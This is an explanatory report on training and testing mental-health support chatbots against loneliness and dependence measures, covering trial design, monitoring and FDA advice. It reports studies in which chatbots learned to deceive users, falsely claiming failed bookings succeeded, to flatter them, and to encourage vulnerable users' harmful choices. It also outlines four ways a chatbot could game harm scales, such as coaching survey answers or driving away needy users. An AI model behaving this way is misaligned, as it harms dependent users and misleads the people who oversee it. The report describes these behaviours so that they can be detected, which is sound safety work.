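Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot with 100 updates, each based on 128 conversations with simulated users. Each of the 12,800 conversations had a score as soon as it ended. If every update had to wait a month for real users' loneliness scores, 100 updates would take more than eight years. A developer could instead train on many old conversations with known scores, as Hong and colleagues did. But those scores come from people who used an earlier chatbot, so they become less informative as training changes the replies.

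It is also hard to tell which reply caused a change. A user who gets 20 replies every evening receives 600 in a month but only one new dependence score. A holiday or a break-up that month could affect the score more than any single reply did. Suppose one reply of a certain kind raises the final dependence score by 0.01 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.73, as in the ChatGPT trial, detecting that effect with 80% probability would require about 84,000 users who received the reply and as many who did not. Yet 30 such replies could together raise dependence by 0.30 points, as much as policy A did in the earlier example.

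*Learning When to Ask* lists rare rewards and the difficulty of crediting earlier actions among the obstacles to training a clinical interviewer, even within one interview. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried rewards that covered up to ten steps of a conversation. Training became unstable, so their main experiments use conversations of one or two steps.

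A developer can shorten the wait by predicting events that happen sooner. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that predicts several user behaviours, each a known time in advance. For a support chatbot, these might include whether the user returns the same night or mentions seeing a friend within a week. Keeping the predictions separate makes it easier to see which one a chatbot is exploiting. The developer would still have to show that these behaviours correlate with changes on the harm scales.

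### How EmoClassifiersV1 reads a chat

OpenAI built 25 automatic classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each one prompts a language model to answer a question about a conversation with yes, no or unsure.

1. A filter removes conversations that are not in English.
2. Five broad classifiers read the whole conversation, looking for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence.
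3. Each of the 20 narrower classifiers is linked to one or more of the broad ones. It runs only if at least one of those returned yes, and otherwise counts as no. This saves computation, because most conversations have little emotional content.
4. Twelve of the narrower classifiers examine the user's messages, for instance for distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Six examine the chatbot's messages, for instance for pet names or clinginess. Two examine an exchange between them.
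5. A single positive message is enough to flag the conversation. A user's score on a classifier is the share of their conversations that it flags.

The last step makes long conversations look more emotional than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with 100. The researchers therefore tested a correction that scores each conversation by the chance that a random sample of *K* messages includes a positive one. With *K* = 10, a conversation with one positive message among 100 scores 0.1 instead of 1. In the ChatGPT trial, this lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but the overall pattern across levels of use stayed the same. For ordinary ChatGPT use, the researchers gave each narrower classifier the whole conversation at once, so errors on single messages could not build up.

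They also compared the flags with survey answers from about 400 heavy users of voice mode. People who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged by the broad classifiers, and more flagged for affection, treating the chatbot as human and seeking support. This shows that the classifiers detect something users themselves report, though the test is an easy one because someone who calls ChatGPT a friend is likely to write to it affectionately. The questions were OpenAI's own, not items from the ADS-9 or the ULS-8, and the paper charts group averages without stating how accurately the flags predict any one person's answers.

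The trial is a harder test because its participants completed the scales. The classifiers flagged more conversations from people who were lonelier at the start and from those who socialised less. The researchers saw no similar pattern for initial dependence or problematic use, but most participants scored near the minimum on both, which left little variation to detect. The classifiers' link with dependence, which a developer would need most, is still unproven.

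### From flags to predicted scores

To build a predictor, a developer needs chats from many users, along with their answers to the ADS-9 or ULS-8 at the start and a month later. A simple version would be

predicted change = *a* + *b* × starting score + *c* × time spent + Σ *wⱼ* × flag*ⱼ*

where flag*ⱼ* is the share of a user's conversations that classifier *j* flagged. The developer estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and the weights *wⱼ* from one group of users and tests the formula on another.

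The formula should predict the change in score rather than the final score. Loneliness changes so little over a month that a formula could predict the final score well by repeating the first one, but it would be useless as a reward. The developer should also check whether the formula predicts better with the flags than without them. Heavier users in the trial had more flagged conversations and became more dependent, so the flags might add no information beyond time spent, and the reward would then mostly penalise long chats.

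*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* does not report a predictor of this kind, although the trial collected 31,857 conversations along with the scale scores. The paper leaves open whether measures from single conversations can be linked to longer-term effects. The model trained on chats with Ash estimates PHQ-9 scores from text, but present depression is probably easier to recognise than a future change in loneliness.

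Recommender systems already use predicted survey answers. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched and trains a model to predict how others would have answered, which helps it choose what to recommend. Viewers rate a single video soon after watching it, however, so YouTube largely avoids having to work out which interactions over a month influenced an answer.

A predictor can also be good enough for monitoring but unsafe as a reward. Its errors may cancel out when averaged over thousands of users, but training steers the chatbot towards replies for which the prediction is too favourable. If a user stops writing "I couldn't cope without you" because the chatbot changes the subject each time, predicted dependence falls while actual dependence may not. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* cites a 2025 system,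 RLUF, that predicted whether users would react positively. Training on its predictions improved results with real users but also created pressure towards reward hacking. Developers should therefore survey a random sample of users after each round of training and refit the predictor to their answers.

The classifiers that examine the chatbot's own messages are easier to use. They can detect a clingy message immediately, so training can penalise it without waiting a month or guessing which reply was responsible. Penalising the chatbot when a user is flagged for seeking support or sharing problems would be a mistake, because people use support chatbots to do those things.

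### Simulated patients who fill in questionnaires

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. Each patient had a profile of beliefs and coping habits based on a dataset that clinical psychologists curated. The simulated patient filled in a clinical scale, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, then talked for ten rounds with a character on Character.AI, a platform for role-playing chatbots. Another model changed the topic when the conversation stalled and steered it towards sensitive subjects. The patient then filled in the scale again, with the conversation as part of its input.

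In one of the two conversation styles tested, PHQ-9 scores rose by at least one point in 45% of 96 conversations, but by five points or more in only 10%. The conversations involved just three simulated patients with depression, so they amount to far fewer than 96 independent cases.

A bigger problem is that the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, while the conversation has only ten rounds. GPT-4o has no two weeks of experience to report, so it can only estimate how a person with this profile would answer after such a conversation. The second score therefore reflects what the model has learned about the effects of unkind replies, which may not match their effects on people. The researchers chose settings that made the model's answers as repeatable as possible, but that doesn't make them accurate.

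Qiu and colleagues also used simulated scores to improve EmoGuard, a safeguard that advises the chatbot every three turns. They revised its instructions after conversations in which the PHQ-9 score rose by at least three points. In both settings they tested, EmoGuard eliminated rises of five points or more. However, they used the same simulation to revise EmoGuard and to test it, and they call for real-world validation.

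### A check with human actors

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) checked a simulation more thoroughly in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They trained a small Google model to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview. The simulated patients had hidden moods and revealed important facts only if the interviewer built rapport and asked the right questions. The reward came from another model, which scored each completed interview on things like diagnosis, communication and safety. It did not depend on any change in the patient's symptoms.

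Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients in 120 text interviews, half with the trained model and half with the original. A separate panel of psychiatrists preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 matched pairs. Training against simulated patients can therefore produce skills that work with people, at least with experts acting as patients.

The simulation was much worse at measuring the size of the improvement. The average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across cases was 2.11 with simulated patients and an automatic grader, but 0.71 with human actors and human graders. The two methods also barely agreed on which cases had improved most (a correlation of 0.09). Part of the gain may come from the model learning what a particular grader scores highly, since its lead on simulated cases fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale when a model from another company graded the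 interviews.

A simulation that correctly predicts the direction of a change in dependence, though not its size, can help a developer choose between two chatbots. But it can't show whether an increase is within a limit of 0.10, because it can't distinguish a rise of 0.05 from one of 0.15.

### Why a few simulated sessions may not show dependence

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Schmidgall and colleagues tested simulated users against real changes in loneliness or dependence. Kirk and colleagues' experiment would make a good test. A developer could give simulated users the same five versions of the chatbot and see whether their attachment and emotional health change as the real participants' did. Unpublished results would be an even better test, because the language model's training data may include the published ones.

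One reason to expect a simulation to fail is that dependence develops partly between conversations, when someone lies awake wanting to talk to the chatbot or turns down an invitation in order to stay home with it. A simulated user has no life between sessions. The developer could have another model generate those days, but its output would then determine whether a friend calls and whether the user answers. If the simulation's instructions specify that the user is becoming attached, a higher dependence score only reflects those instructions.

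Even a good simulation of three sessions would miss effects that take longer to appear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's enjoyment of the warmer chatbots declined slightly over 20 sessions while their separation distress grew, so a three-session simulation might show the enjoyment but not the distress.

Simulated users are better suited to testing single situations. A developer can have a simulated user say they cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting, and check whether the chatbot encourages this choice. This test doesn't require predicting how lonely the user will be next month.

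### Models that learned to exploit their users

In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so.

The chatbot learned this even when only 2% of users gave such ratings. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice, and this held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In a trial with 330 users per chatbot, 2% is about seven people, too few to noticeably change an average.

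The attempted remedies worked poorly. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. Adding standard safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. The study shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behavior, but it used only simulated users designed to be exploitable, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product.

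Zhang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether the chatbot can tell users apart. They used the training setup from *RLVER*, in which about a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. After training, the researchers gave the chatbot 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had been at fault in a conflict. Other readers had judged half of these people to be at fault.

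When users' wishes were hidden during training, the chatbot became more willing to side with everyone. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users, it told 3 to 4 percentage points more of the at-fault writers that they were in the right. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate of siding with at-fault writers rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request. When the training conversations stated what users wanted, the chatbot mostly targeted the approval-seekers, siding with at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

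A support chatbot that stores months of conversations can probably identify users who depend heavily on it, so targeting those users seems the greater danger. An anonymous chatbot without memory may be more likely to become too agreeable with everyone. Developers who train with simulated users should also report how many of them seek approval, because the Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues trained without approval-seeking users did not become more agreeable.

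The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote users' well-being, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its model overly flattering. Standard tests may give little warning. Tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often missed the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' models and the greater agreeableness in Zhang and colleagues' main models.

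### Four ways to game a harm scale

The experiments on user feedback rewarded approval. Penalizing loneliness or dependence creates different incentives, and a chatbot could lower these scores in at least four ways without helping anyone. Each should leave a sign, which the developer should keep out of the reward for the same reason that the held-out scale is kept out.

**Coaching users' answers.** A chatbot might tell users that needing a nightly talk is self-care, not dependence. Users could then honestly give lower answers to the Craving items without needing the chatbot any less. If the coaching happens shortly before each expected survey, Craving scores will be higher on surveys sent on random, unannounced dates. Steady coaching would affect both, so the developer should also look for falling Craving scores among users who still return within minutes of every outage.

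The chatbot can lower the ULS-8 loneliness score by presenting itself as someone to turn to, as in the earlier example. The sign of this is that the score falls but the answers to the added "There are people" items and the number of human contacts don't improve.

A chatbot could avoid bad scores by driving away the users who would report them, for example by being curt with its neediest users until they leave before the next survey. Suppose one group uses the old chatbot and another uses the new one, and each includes 100 users who start with high dependence scores. If 80 of these users complete the final survey in the old chatbot's group but only 50 do in the new one's, while other users complete it at the same rate in both groups, the new chatbot may be driving away highly dependent users. EmoAgent's simulations could not reveal this problem, because the simulated patients stayed for all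 ten rounds however the chatbot treated them.

Training that penalises craving might shift users' reliance into forms that no questionnaire item covers. For example, a chatbot might replace long evening talks with advice on small decisions throughout the day, such as how to answer a partner's message or whether to go to a party. Users might feel no craving because the chatbot is never away for long, and the Craving items don't ask about decisions. A planned week without the chatbot could expose this. If users find that week harder than earlier users did, although their dependence scores are no higher, the scale is missing some of their reliance.

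## Testing with people and watching for deterioration

Developers need a trial with people because simulations can't settle whether harm limits protect users. The trial should randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on symptom relief alone, the same chatbot trained with harm limits, or no chatbot.

### What the three groups can show

Comparing the two chatbots shows what the limits change. The pairing works if the limits reduce dependence and deterioration while sacrificing little symptom relief, for instance no more than one point on the PHQ-9. The developer has to set that margin before seeing the results. The group without a chatbot is necessary because equal deterioration rates in the two chatbot groups could mean that both chatbots are harmless or that both do the same damage.

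*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design on a small scale, assigning 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Questionnaires alone are probably a better control than a waiting list, which advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought "may not be ideal" (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). All participants should keep their usual care, and researchers should ask the control group whether they use other chatbots, since some will use ChatGPT anyway.

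The trial also needs a measure of depression other than the PHQ-9. In *GET.ON Mood Enhancer*, Ebert, Lehr and colleagues (2014) planned telephone interviews by trained raters who did not know which treatment a person had received. They also planned to check whether an online treatment changed people's attitudes towards seeking professional help. A trial of support chatbots should include both.

### When to give each scale

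Many chatbot trials have been short. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports one in which 160 people used either a generative or a rule-based version of the chatbot Woebot for two weeks, with no follow-up. Twelve weeks of access would allow more time for dependence to develop.

| When | Symptom scale | Harm scales |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | PHQ-9 | Loneliness and human contact, plus dependence for people who already use a chatbot |
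| Week 1 | None | Dependence |
| Every two weeks | PHQ-9 | None |
| Week 6 | PHQ-9 | All, including unwanted effects |
| Week 12, just before access stops | PHQ-9 and interview | All |
| Two weeks after access stops | PHQ-9 | Dependence and unwanted effects |
| Eight weeks after access stops | PHQ-9 and interview | All |

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of an online treatment for excessive worry about appearance. Early on, 15 people (32%) receiving the treatment reported mild adverse events, such as more anxiety, compared with 6 (13%) in supportive therapy. By three months, only four people still had these problems. Measuring adverse events only once, early in the trial, would have made the treatment look much worse than it was.

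Each full reading should include an open question about unwanted effects. In *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for better sleep, someone answered such a question by saying they had come to rely on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary. A sleep disturbance scale would not have shown this reliance.

### Why the reading after access stops matters

The two users described at the start both went from 16 to 8 on the PHQ-9, but only one would return to 15 after losing the chatbot. Testers can identify that user by repeating the PHQ-9 after access stops. They should wait two weeks, because the questionnaire covers the previous two weeks and an earlier test would include days with the chatbot.

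Scores can also rise after week 12 because of winter or exams. To account for this, the researchers can randomly choose half of each chatbot group to keep access. Suppose those who keep access stay at an average of 8, and the group that never had a chatbot averages 13. If those who lose access rise to 13, their relief lasted only while they had the chatbot. If they rise to 15, they are worse off than if they had never had it, which is much stronger evidence of harmful dependence.

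With 1,100 people in each half, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points. Researchers must warn participants about the end date and offer other help. They should also restore access for anyone who gets much worse, and record that they did so.

The workplace courses that Economides and colleagues tested produced gains that people still had a month later, so lasting benefit is possible. But those courses taught fixed lessons and then ended, whereas a support chatbot offers a conversation that users may want again every evening.

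### How many people the trial needs

To compare two deterioration rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the sum is

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200 people per group.

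Two percentage points may sound too small to bother with, but in an app with a million users they are 20,000 people. Differences in averages need smaller groups:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Deterioration of 7% instead of 5% | 2,200 |
| Deterioration of 10% instead of 5% | 430 |
| 0.10 points of average dependence (SD 0.73) | 840 |
| 1 point on the PHQ-9 (SD 5) | 390 |

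A trial of 400 people per group could therefore show that a chatbot relieves depression and still miss a 40% increase in the number of people who deteriorate. Even large differences can remain uncertain in small trials. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* found that the deterioration rate was 10.9 percentage points lower with a self-help book than on a waiting list, but the 95% confidence interval for this reduction ran from −0.2 to 21.9.

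The 2,200 must be people who complete the final questionnaire. If only 40% of participants do, each group has to start with about 5,500 people, or 16,500 across the three groups. Planning for such losses is normal. Dülsen, Barck and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical- and Cost Effectiveness of a Guided Internet-Based Intervention for Children*, needed 130 participants and planned to recruit 306 because they expected 50 to 60% to drop out.

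### What dropout can hide

Recruiting more people restores the trial's power, but it doesn't reveal what happened to those who left. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, 400 finish, and 16 of the finishers have deteriorated. The published rate would be 4%. The true rate could be anywhere between these two:

- If none of the 600 who left deteriorated, it is 16 / 1,000 = 1.6%.
- If all of them did, it is (16 + 600) / 1,000 = 61.6%.

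Neither extreme is likely, but the data can't exclude them, and the range is 30 times as wide as the difference the trial is designed to detect. The ChatGPT trial had a similar completion rate (39%), as did the app group in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*. At follow-up, the researchers had data on adverse events for 211 of the 523 people in the app group (40%) and 307 of the 522 controls (59%). Nineteen of the 211 had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, so the true rate in the app group lies between 3.6% and 63%. The paper reports similar rates of deterioration with the app (9%) and without it (10%), but this is little reassurance because the rates cover only the people who remained, who were a smaller share of the app group than of the controls.

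Even a few missing people can change the conclusion of a small trial. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) reviews 17 trials, one of which reported deterioration in 3% of treated adolescents (one person) and 8% of controls (three people). When the researchers counted missing cases as worse, the treated group's rate rose to 12.1% (four people). One control had also dropped out, and counting that person as worse would raise the control rate to about 11%. With missing people counted as worse in both groups, the treatment no longer seemed to protect against deterioration. In another trial in the review, counting missing cases as worse raised the treated group's rate from 0% to 11%.

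The best remedy for missing data is to keep more people in the assessments. Ebert and colleagues planned to ask participants who stopped the treatment to keep attending the assessments, or at least to provide the main outcome. Economides and colleagues paid people for each questionnaire whether or not they used the app, and 93% were still answering a month after the courses. Even with only 7% missing, the share of people who deteriorated could differ by seven percentage points, depending on whether none or all of the missing people got worse.

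Researchers can narrow the range further by phoning a random sample of those who left. If they call 100 of the 600, reach them all and find that 10 have deteriorated, the estimate for the whole group is (16 + 60) / 1,000 = 7.6%, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12%. This is far more informative than a range of 1.6 to 61.6%, but only if nearly everyone in the sample answers.

### What therapy-chatbot trials have monitored

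The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms and gives the number of participants as 106, probably the number who received Therabot. With about 105 people in each group, the deterioration rate would have had to rise from 5% to roughly 17% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

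Clinicians supervised every response in the Therabot trial and had to step in 13 times, for instance to correct inappropriate medical advice, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). At the same rate, 100,000 users would need about 12,000 interventions, and Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every message on that scale. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so its results describe a supervised chatbot used by people at lower risk.

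Other trials have used lighter monitoring. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, participants reported any health problem, whether or not the app had caused it, and clinical researchers checked the reports weekly. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the controls reported at least one problem, and none was serious. This is useful evidence that severe harm was not frequent. But the count included injuries and infections, which a chatbot doesn't cause and which would obscure a modest rise in depression or family conflict.

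Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. Only two, the Therabot and Woebot studies, reported formally monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 defined an adverse event. None used a validated instrument for harms specific to generative AI, such as failing to respond to a crisis. The Woebot team searched chats and session notes and recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover.

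Trials of mental health apps in general are little better at reporting adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that 55 of 171 such trials reported them. The deterioration rate across 13 app groups was 6.7%. The odds of deteriorating were 0.79 times those of controls, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01, so the apps may have protected some people. But most trials contributed nothing to that estimate. Only one of Dülsen and Baumeister's 17 trials used a validated questionnaire on negative effects.

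### Who acts on a bad score

A questionnaire can prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. In psychotherapy, software often compares a patient's scores with the course expected from earlier patients' data. When a patient does much worse than expected, the software warns the therapist, who can raise the problem with the patient and change the treatment. More than 40 randomised trials have tested such feedback, according to *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*.

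Therapists need the warnings because they rarely expect their patients to get worse. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which therapists predicted that 3 of 550 patients would deteriorate, but 40 did.

Feedback usually has a small benefit, and warnings seem to help most when they come with guidance on what to do next. The largest analysis in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, which covers 58 studies, found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on symptoms, or about three quarters of a point on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5. For patients who were doing worse than expected, the effect was 0.17. It was 0.35 to 0.49 in analyses where these patients' therapists also received tools to help them decide what to change. Dropout also fell slightly.

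*Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an older analysis of five studies in which 20% of patients deteriorated without feedback and 12% with it. A later analysis of 12 studies found an average effect on health outcomes of only 0.10, which had disappeared by follow-up. A drop of eight percentage points in deterioration is therefore too optimistic a forecast for a chatbot.

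These trials all had a therapist who knew the patient. For a chatbot, several candidates could take on part of that role:

- **The chatbot** can respond at once, for example by trying a different exercise. But its replies may have caused the problem, and training that penalises warnings could teach it to coach users' answers.
- **An automated monitor** can read every conversation. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* argues for continuous oversight that is independent of the chatbot. Software can find a dangerous reply, but it can't take over a person's care.
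- **The user's own doctor** can change their treatment. The FDA's advisers wanted patients to have a plan with a health professional in case symptoms escalate. Many people who use a support chatbot have no such professional.
- **A clinician employed by the developer** is the closest substitute, provided that this person can call the user, pause the chatbot or arrange other care.

The developer should test this arrangement as well as the chatbot. In the trial, the developer could randomly assign users who trigger a warning to receive either a call from a clinician or only a message with advice. Users in immediate danger would always get a call. The monitoring must also continue after release, because if clinicians' calls kept deterioration at 5% in the trial, more users might deteriorate when the same chatbot is used without them.

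### Suicidal thoughts and false alarms

A positive answer to item 9 of the PHQ-9, which covers thoughts of death or self-harm, needs a faster response than the total score. Among participants who answered at follow-up in the self-guided app trial, 23% of the app group and 24% of controls reported suicidal thoughts. If a similar share gave a positive answer to item 9 in a trial with 2,200 participants per group, clinicians would have about 500 people to assess in each group, including the one without a chatbot. The trial needs enough staff for these assessments before it opens.

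Economides and colleagues avoided the suicide item by using the PHQ-8. This is easier to run and defensible for short courses given to working adults, but some users of a support chatbot will be suicidal whether or not its developer asks. In one of the trials in Dülsen and Baumeister's review, researchers gave adolescents the suicide item every week. When one participant was deteriorating, they referred that person to standard care but kept them in the study, which protected the participant without losing the data. Developers should also ask the item weekly, and only at times when someone can respond the same day.

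Five of the 21 chatbot studies excluded suicidal people, which makes a trial safer to run but leaves the chatbot untested with the users at highest risk. A reasonable compromise is to start with people at lower risk and admit others once the response has proved reliable.

Frequent questionnaires also produce more false alarms. With six forms in 12 weeks, about 10% of users whose depression has not changed (220 in a group of 2,200) will exceed the reliable change limit at least once, compared with 2.5% with a single form, assuming that the errors on the later forms are independent. Repeating the PHQ-9 a few days later would remove many of these alarms, but nobody should wait for a second form after a positive answer to item 9.

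In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. The team reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. The speed is encouraging, but reviewers who see hundreds of alerts that lead to no action may start to skim them. Missed cases are harder to count because nobody reviews conversations that triggered no alert, so clinicians should also read a random sample of those.

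### Questionnaire burden and privacy

The full set of scales proposed here has 68 questions, including extra items on loneliness, contact and chatbot harms. Answering them can be unpleasant. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* lists anxiety about choosing a wrong answer, guilt over missed entries, fatigue and greater awareness of symptoms among the possible effects of symptom tracking. It is unclear how common these effects are, because researchers seldom check for them. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* found that 15 of 77 studies of mood monitoring reported adverse events, and 13 reported whether anyone's mood had worsened.

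All three groups answer the same forms, so the burden of answering them shouldn't bias the comparison between groups. It could still increase deterioration in all three or lead people to drop out, so the schedule above includes the full set of forms only three times after the start.

Monitoring also requires data that many users would rather not share. A clinician can't call an anonymous user, and without contact details, nobody can send a questionnaire after access ends. Privacy practices vary widely, and Olisaeloka and colleagues describe one proposed chatbot that would store data only on the user's device. That would protect users' privacy well but prevent the developer from noticing that someone is getting worse.

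An independent research team could hold names and contact details, while the developer sees answers labeled only with a code. The Therabot team kept its conversations on secure servers and never trained the chatbot on them. A developer that wants to use harm scores in training can't promise that, so it should ask for separate consent. Users who refuse should still get the safety monitoring.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

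The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (FDA, 2025) records support for several parts of the trial described here. Members wanted stronger comparison groups than waiting lists, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning and the rate at which a device misses safety events. After release, they wanted developers to track engagement, possible overuse and changes in performance, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events.

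The committee named worsening symptoms, dependence and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot as risks. But neither FDA summary includes a loneliness or dependence scale, so a developer could follow the advice just by recording hours of use, which are a poor guide to dependence.

The advice isn't binding, and it concerns products intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. The chair said the meeting would not cover widely available general tools. At the public hearing, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, argued that wellness chatbots could remain low-risk under existing guidance. Many support chatbots may therefore never have to meet these expectations, even if their users are as depressed as the patients in a trial.

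Speakers disagreed about who should retest a chatbot when its model changes. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot work, thought developers should do it and the FDA should audit the process, while a speaker from Complear Health wanted independent bodies involved. No developer can repeat a trial of 16,500 people for every update. A more realistic rule would be to release each update to a random share of users, keep the rest on the version that passed the trial, and compare the two groups on the harm scales before releasing the update to everyone.
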